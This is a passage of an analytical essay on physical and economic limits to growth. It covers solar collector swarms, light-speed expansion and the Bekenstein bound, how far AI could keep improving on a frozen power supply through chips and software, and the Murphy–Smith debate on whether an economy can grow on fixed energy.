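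Collectors could be far thinner than that. The solar film that Binder designed for use on the ground weighs 100 grams per square metre. A swarm of collectors that light, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would weigh about 2.8 × 10²² kilograms, less than half as much as the Moon. A swarm closer to the Sun could be smaller and lighter. The computers and radiators would add to the weight, but the solar system appears to have enough material.

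The swarm would also have to shed heat. If it formed a nearly complete shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, it could lose heat only outwards, and its temperature would settle at about 120°C. Computers that had to run at 27°C would need radiators 1.7 times as far out, with three times the area.

Capturing the Sun's whole output, rather than only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would allow 31 more doublings. These would take about 900 years at 2.3 per cent growth and about 140 years at 15 per cent. Anders Sandberg, in *Energy requirements of the singularity*, projected from past trends that people would need the Sun's whole output in 911 years. His date is earlier than Murphy's because he extrapolated electricity use, which doubled every 19.3 years, rather than all energy use. He also calculated that converting all the matter in the solar system into energy would extend growth only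 to about 1,600 years from now.

### The speed of light

After the Sun, growth would need other stars, and no one can reach them faster than light. Suppose a civilization expands in every direction at the speed of light, c. After t years it occupies a sphere of radius ct, with a volume of

V = (4/3)πc³t³

The energy and matter within reach grow with this volume, as the cube of time. The volume's yearly growth rate is 3/t after t years of expansion, so it falls from 15 per cent after 20 years to 2.3 per cent after 130 years and 0.3 per cent after a thousand. Exponential growth needs a constant rate, so the supply of energy and matter must eventually fall behind it.

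Nachtrieb and Smith express the same limit as a distance. To keep energy use growing at a rate r, the civilization's radius X must grow at a rate r/3, so its edge moves at speed rX/3. That speed reaches the speed of light when X = 3c/r. At 15 per cent growth, this radius is 20 light-years, and the stars within it give off about 130 times as much energy as the Sun. On their assumptions, the civilization would reach this limit only 33 years after using up the Sun's whole output. In practice it would fall behind sooner, because its energy use would double every 4.6 years and the nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is 4.4 light-years away.

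Better computers could not avoid this limit by storing ever more information in the same space. The Bekenstein bound, from black hole physics, limits the information in any object to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by its mass in kilograms and its radius in metres. Present chips are far below this bound. But over time t, the mass within reach grows at most as t³ and the radius as t, so Sandberg concludes that information can grow at most as t⁴. Doubling the time therefore allows up to 16 times as much information, but this growth is polynomial, so exponential growth at any rate eventually overtakes it.

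Even reversible computers would need matter to store their results, and cubic growth in the matter within reach would not last forever. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, galaxies now more than about 17 billion light-years away are already out of reach, even at the speed of light.

Sandberg discusses one possible exception. The physicist Frank Tipler showed that in a universe that collapses in the right way, computers could speed up without limit and carry out an infinite number of operations before the end. Our universe, however, appears to be expanding forever. Sandberg wonders whether a civilization could create a small collapsing region, but even if it could, the computers inside could never send their results out.

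## Could AI keep improving if its energy supply stopped growing?

AI companies could keep improving AI even if their power supply stopped growing, because effective compute also depends on chips and software. Queues for grid connections, local votes or a long recession could hold their supply near its present level. This could happen long before waste heat limits AI, which would take decades even if data centres' energy use grew by 15 per cent a year.

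Companies would keep replacing old chips, which at the present rate would raise computing per watt by 40 per cent a year. The leading developers could also take a larger share of the available electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the total stayed fixed and both companies' capacity grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently did, they would use all of it in 14 to 16 months.

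After that, progress would depend mostly on software. The table assumes that compute for frontier training now grows fivefold a year and would grow 1.4-fold a year if the power supply stopped growing. AI performance tends to improve with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the last column gives growth in orders of magnitude per year.

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute now | Growth with power frozen | Pace compared with now |
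|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 2.8× | 45% |
| 3× | 15× | 4.2× | 53% |
| 10× | 50× | 14× | 67% |

On these figures, a freeze would slow AI progress by a third to a half. But this holds only if software would improve just as fast without more computing, which many researchers doubt.

### How much room is left?

In 2025, Forethought estimated how far each source of effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints. The gains from these sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

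| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | How efficiently people learn |
| Chips | 6 | The Landauer limit, without reversible computing |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and total energy 3,000-fold |
| The rest of the Sun's output | 9 | A billion times as much energy again |

The total is 32 orders of magnitude, of which 18 would remain if power never grew. Present chip technology could deliver only about 2 of the 6 orders of magnitude listed for chips. The energy figure is already slightly too high, because Forethought started from AI using 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI-focused data centres used about half a per cent in 2025.

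The software figure matters most if power stops growing, but it is also the least certain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform in about 30 years. It then assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, making the step up from GPT-4 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If one of GPT-6's computations is counted as equal to one of the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn as much. Closing that gap would make training 5 orders of magnitude more efficient.

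Software could also become better than the brain. People spend little of their time on focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing useful, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. Tom Davidson and a colleague estimate that improving on these would gain another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. This brings the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

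The first step looks too large. GPT-6, which OpenAI released in 2026, can't plausibly have used 10²⁹ FLOP, because a gigawatt of H100s running at peak speed for a year would perform less than half of that. Starting from a typical frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP instead reduces the gap with human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 2, and the middle estimate from 12 to 9. The gap would be larger if today's models still learn less overall than a person does.

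The brain's computing speed is also uncertain. In a 2020 review of the evidence, Joseph Carlsmith judged 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, a range that moves the lifetime figure by two orders of magnitude in either direction. Starting from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the room for improvement ranges from 4 orders of magnitude with the least favourable values combined to 14 with the most favourable. The allowance for improving on the brain is little more than an informed guess, and Forethought calls its note rough.

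Even 4 orders of magnitude would be a lot of room for improvement. Software that improved threefold a year would take about eight years to use it up, and 25 years to use up 12 orders of magnitude.

### A brain on 20 watts

The brain is also the best evidence that capable thought doesn't require much energy. It runs on about 20 watts, so in 30 years it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, as much as an average American household uses in six months. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s uses nearly 4,000 times as much, even if the chips run at peak efficiency.

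The difference between the machines themselves is smaller. In his dialogue on Do the Math, Murphy pointed out that his university's supercomputer drew 5 megawatts, 50,000 times as much as a person. A single H100 now does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches the middle estimate for the brain. With its share of the server and cooling, it draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 70 times as much as the brain.

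A brain needs a body, and together they use about 100 watts. Murphy adds that modern farming and food distribution use about ten units of energy for each unit people eat. Feeding someone therefore takes about a kilowatt, not much less than running the chip, before counting homes, schools or travel.

Each person also has to learn separately, whereas a company can train a model once and run millions of copies, which spreads the energy used in training across all of them. The usual estimates for a short chatbot reply are roughly a quarter of a watt-hour. A brain uses that much energy in about 45 seconds, which is less time than many people would need to write the reply.

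The comparison with lifetime learning also leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have prepared babies' brains for learning, while engineers have to find an equivalent design themselves. The brain also stores and processes information in the same place, which saves most of the energy that chips spend on moving data. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on 20 watts, but better software alone may not be enough to bring present chips close to that level.

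### How fast is software improving?

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report on work at Epoch AI that tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

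This is a price, though, and software is only one reason for its fall. Roughly,

price per task = computation per task × cost of each computation × markup

Better software lowers the first factor, and cheaper hardware lowers the second. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall by 1.3 leaves a tenfold fall to be explained by software and markups. Hardware can explain even less of the recent fall, because the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

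Markups are harder to remove. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks.

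*The Price of Progress* (2025) avoids much of this problem by looking at open models, which any company can host, so competition keeps markups low. After removing the fall in hardware prices, it estimates that software contributes about a threefold improvement a year. The IEA's estimate suggests larger gains, with energy per task falling at least tenfold a year, and a price war can't reduce the energy a task needs. However, the two estimates cover different tasks, and results vary widely even between two mathematics tests. The paper cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.2-fold on the other.

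Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that developers can also tune their models to popular tests. A low price for answering a test question therefore doesn't guarantee a low price for useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models some of its staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

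These figures mostly cover running models, and running them on little energy partly depends on energy-intensive training. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, which lets the small model score higher than it otherwise could. If a fixed power supply prevented developers from training larger models, they would eventually have no source of better answers for training small ones.

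For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because Anthropic's researchers were using AI.

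The public cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This is good evidence that software progress can accelerate by itself, but it doesn't show that progress would continue on fixed compute, because Anthropic's compute was growing the whole time. By Epoch AI's estimate, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

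### Does better software need more computing?

Researchers find better software largely by trial and error. They train models with and without a change and compare the results, and each trial uses chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that only a minority of the research computing went into the final training runs of models it released. Some ideas help small models but not large ones, so researchers have to repeat the most promising trials at a larger scale.

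Some past software gains depended more directly on growing scale. In 2025 Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT tried to account for an earlier estimate that software had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that all the others added less than another tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with compute, so a developer who had stayed at the 2012 scale would have gained far less from the switch.

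Researchers might still find improvements if their power supply stopped growing. A company that already trains at 10²⁶ FLOP would keep the transformer's full advantage, and the same study found that many other improvements hardly depended on scale. But those improvements were smaller, and they may be a better guide to future progress than the 22,000-fold total.

More recent gains have also come with more computing. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. Around the time these models arrived, developers began using more computing both to answer questions and to train models by trial and error. If its power supply stopped growing, a company that had its models spend longer on each answer would have to serve fewer users.

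AI could make up for scarce compute by doing more of the researchers' own work. How far this can go depends on whether better ideas and more careful planning can replace experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress becomes twice as fast, but doubling labour alone makes it only 46 per cent faster. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips too. Counting those chips separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up from about 80 per cent to less than half.

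In this formula labour can always replace compute, but each further cut in compute takes more labour to offset. Other formulas allow much more or much less substitution. In the table, research compute stays fixed and AI multiplies research labour by 10 or 100. Each row uses a different elasticity of substitution. The weights are 0.55 and 0.45 in every row except the last, where they don't matter.

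| How easily labour replaces compute | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity of 2) | 4.8× | 35× |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1, Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5× | 13× |
| With difficulty (elasticity of 0.5) | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| Not at all | 1× | 1× |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. In their basic model, labour replaced compute easily. In a second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, extra labour was of little use without extra compute. The data can't show which model is right, because the companies hired people and bought chips at the same time.

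A power freeze would distinguish between the two possibilities, because the number of chips would stop growing while AI labour became cheaper. Progress could still be limited by the research steps that AI doesn't speed up. Thomas Kwa has examined the case where AI speeds up only coding. If the other steps took half of researchers' time and nothing could replace them, even instant coding could at most double research output. He notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

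Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easiest ideas. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines this with the help that AI gives to its own development:

R = χa / σ

In the formula R = aχ/σ, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of further research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and gets into the next system, and σ is how much harder the next improvement is. If an improvement could make research 30 per cent more productive, but only two-thirds of that gain survives and the next improvement is 25 per cent harder, then R is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. Each gain then leads to a smaller one, whereas if R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one.

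In Burtsev's main example, research becomes twice as hard halfway to a method's limit and five times as hard 80 per cent of the way there. If the strength of the feedback stayed constant, a loop that started with R = 3 would fall below 1 after going two-thirds of the way to the limit. Self-improvement would then die down until someone found a new method with a higher limit.

In the basic model, more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change R, so a power freeze would slow self-improvement without stopping it. But Burtsev also lists experimental capacity among the things that can reduce χ. If AI produced thousands of good ideas and there were only enough chips to test a hundred, most of the gain would be wasted and R would fall.

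METR had considered a large speed-up surprising because of diminishing returns and the industry's reliance on growing compute. It then found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This makes a sudden halt unlikely, though METR was studying a company whose compute was still growing fast. If a freeze cut software gains from threefold to twofold a year, effective compute would still grow 2.8-fold a year, a little over a third of the present pace measured in orders of magnitude.

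### Can an economy grow on fixed energy?

Murphy doubts that an economy could keep growing for long on a fixed energy supply. In the dinner conversation on Do the Math, he and an economist imagine a world where population and energy use are constant but output keeps rising. Spending on energy starts at about 10 per cent of output. If the price of energy stayed the same while output grew by 2 per cent a year, that share would fall to 1 per cent in 116 years and 0.1 per cent in 233.

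Murphy finds it absurd that energy's share of economic output could shrink indefinitely. If energy became cheap enough, one person could buy all of it, and everything else would stop. Other people would then offer more for it, so its share of output must have a floor, which the economist suggests is 1 per cent. Murphy concludes that once energy reaches that floor, its price must rise in step with output, and any further growth is just inflation.

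In a scathing 2012 reply, the economist Noah Smith points out that air is also finite and essential, but it costs nothing and nobody tries to buy it all. He argues that anyone who tried would push up the price until they had to stop, and would then probably sell at a loss.

Smith is right that no one could buy the whole energy supply at a low price. A low price reflects the value of one more unit, and the price would soar long before a buyer had bought everything. His comparison with air is weaker, because there is more air than anyone wants, while under a cap people would want more energy than they could have.

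Whether energy would become cheap depends on how easily people can replace it with other inputs. Stern and Kander found that substitution is difficult, which implies the opposite of what Murphy and the economist assume. In the earlier example with an elasticity of one half and energy at 7 per cent of costs, output would grow only about sixfold if all other inputs grew tenfold while energy and its efficiency stayed fixed. Energy's share of costs would rise from 7 to 43 per cent. Output could never exceed about 14 times its starting level, however much labour and machinery people added.

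This argument supports Murphy's conclusion better than his own does, because in it growth stops when energy becomes expensive rather than absurdly cheap. But it assumes fixed efficiency. Each doubling of the useful work people get from a joule would double the ceiling.

Murphy thinks efficiency may have only one more doubling left overall. Electric motors are already about 90 per cent efficient, and heating a litre of water by one degree will always take 4,184 joules. He says he would be more hopeful if many devices were 0.01 per cent efficient. Computer chips are far below even that. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, they reach about 0.00003 per cent of what Forethought thinks the Landauer limit allows, and software could add to the possible gains. Murphy's argument therefore applies much better to steel, food and heating than to computing.

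The economist in the dialogue makes a similar point with virtual reality, where people could enjoy mansions and trips to Paris while using little energy. Murphy replies that some would refuse to live that way, and that everyone would still have to eat. Smith answers that growth doesn't require everybody to take part. If a hundred people refused and their lives never improved, the average could still rise.

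In an epilogue, Murphy accepts that knowledge and quality of life could keep improving in a society with constant energy use and output, but he calls this development, not growth. Smith says this concedes the whole argument, because economists would count such improvements as growth. Smith slightly overstates the concession, since Murphy also doubts that life could keep getting better by 2 per cent a year for thousands of years. Smith also expects growth to end eventually, but he thinks it will end because people become satisfied, perhaps after learning to change their own desires. He adds that economists' models of long-run growth cover decades, not millennia.

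The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan have debated whether value itself has a limit. Hanson argues that it does, because there are only so many atoms and people can get only so much value from rearranging them. At 2 per cent growth, the economy would be 10⁷⁰ times its present size in about 8,100 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support more than today's world economy.

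Hanson's argument also needs the premise that people can't keep finding arrangements of atoms that they value exponentially more. A limit on the number of atoms doesn't establish this, because a better proof or piece of music may take no more matter or energy than a worse one. Nobody can prove the premise from physics, which limits joules and bits but not what people would give up for a particular arrangement. Over 8,000 years the premise is still very plausible, because a listener would have trouble finding 230 symphonies in a row that each seemed twice as good as the one before.
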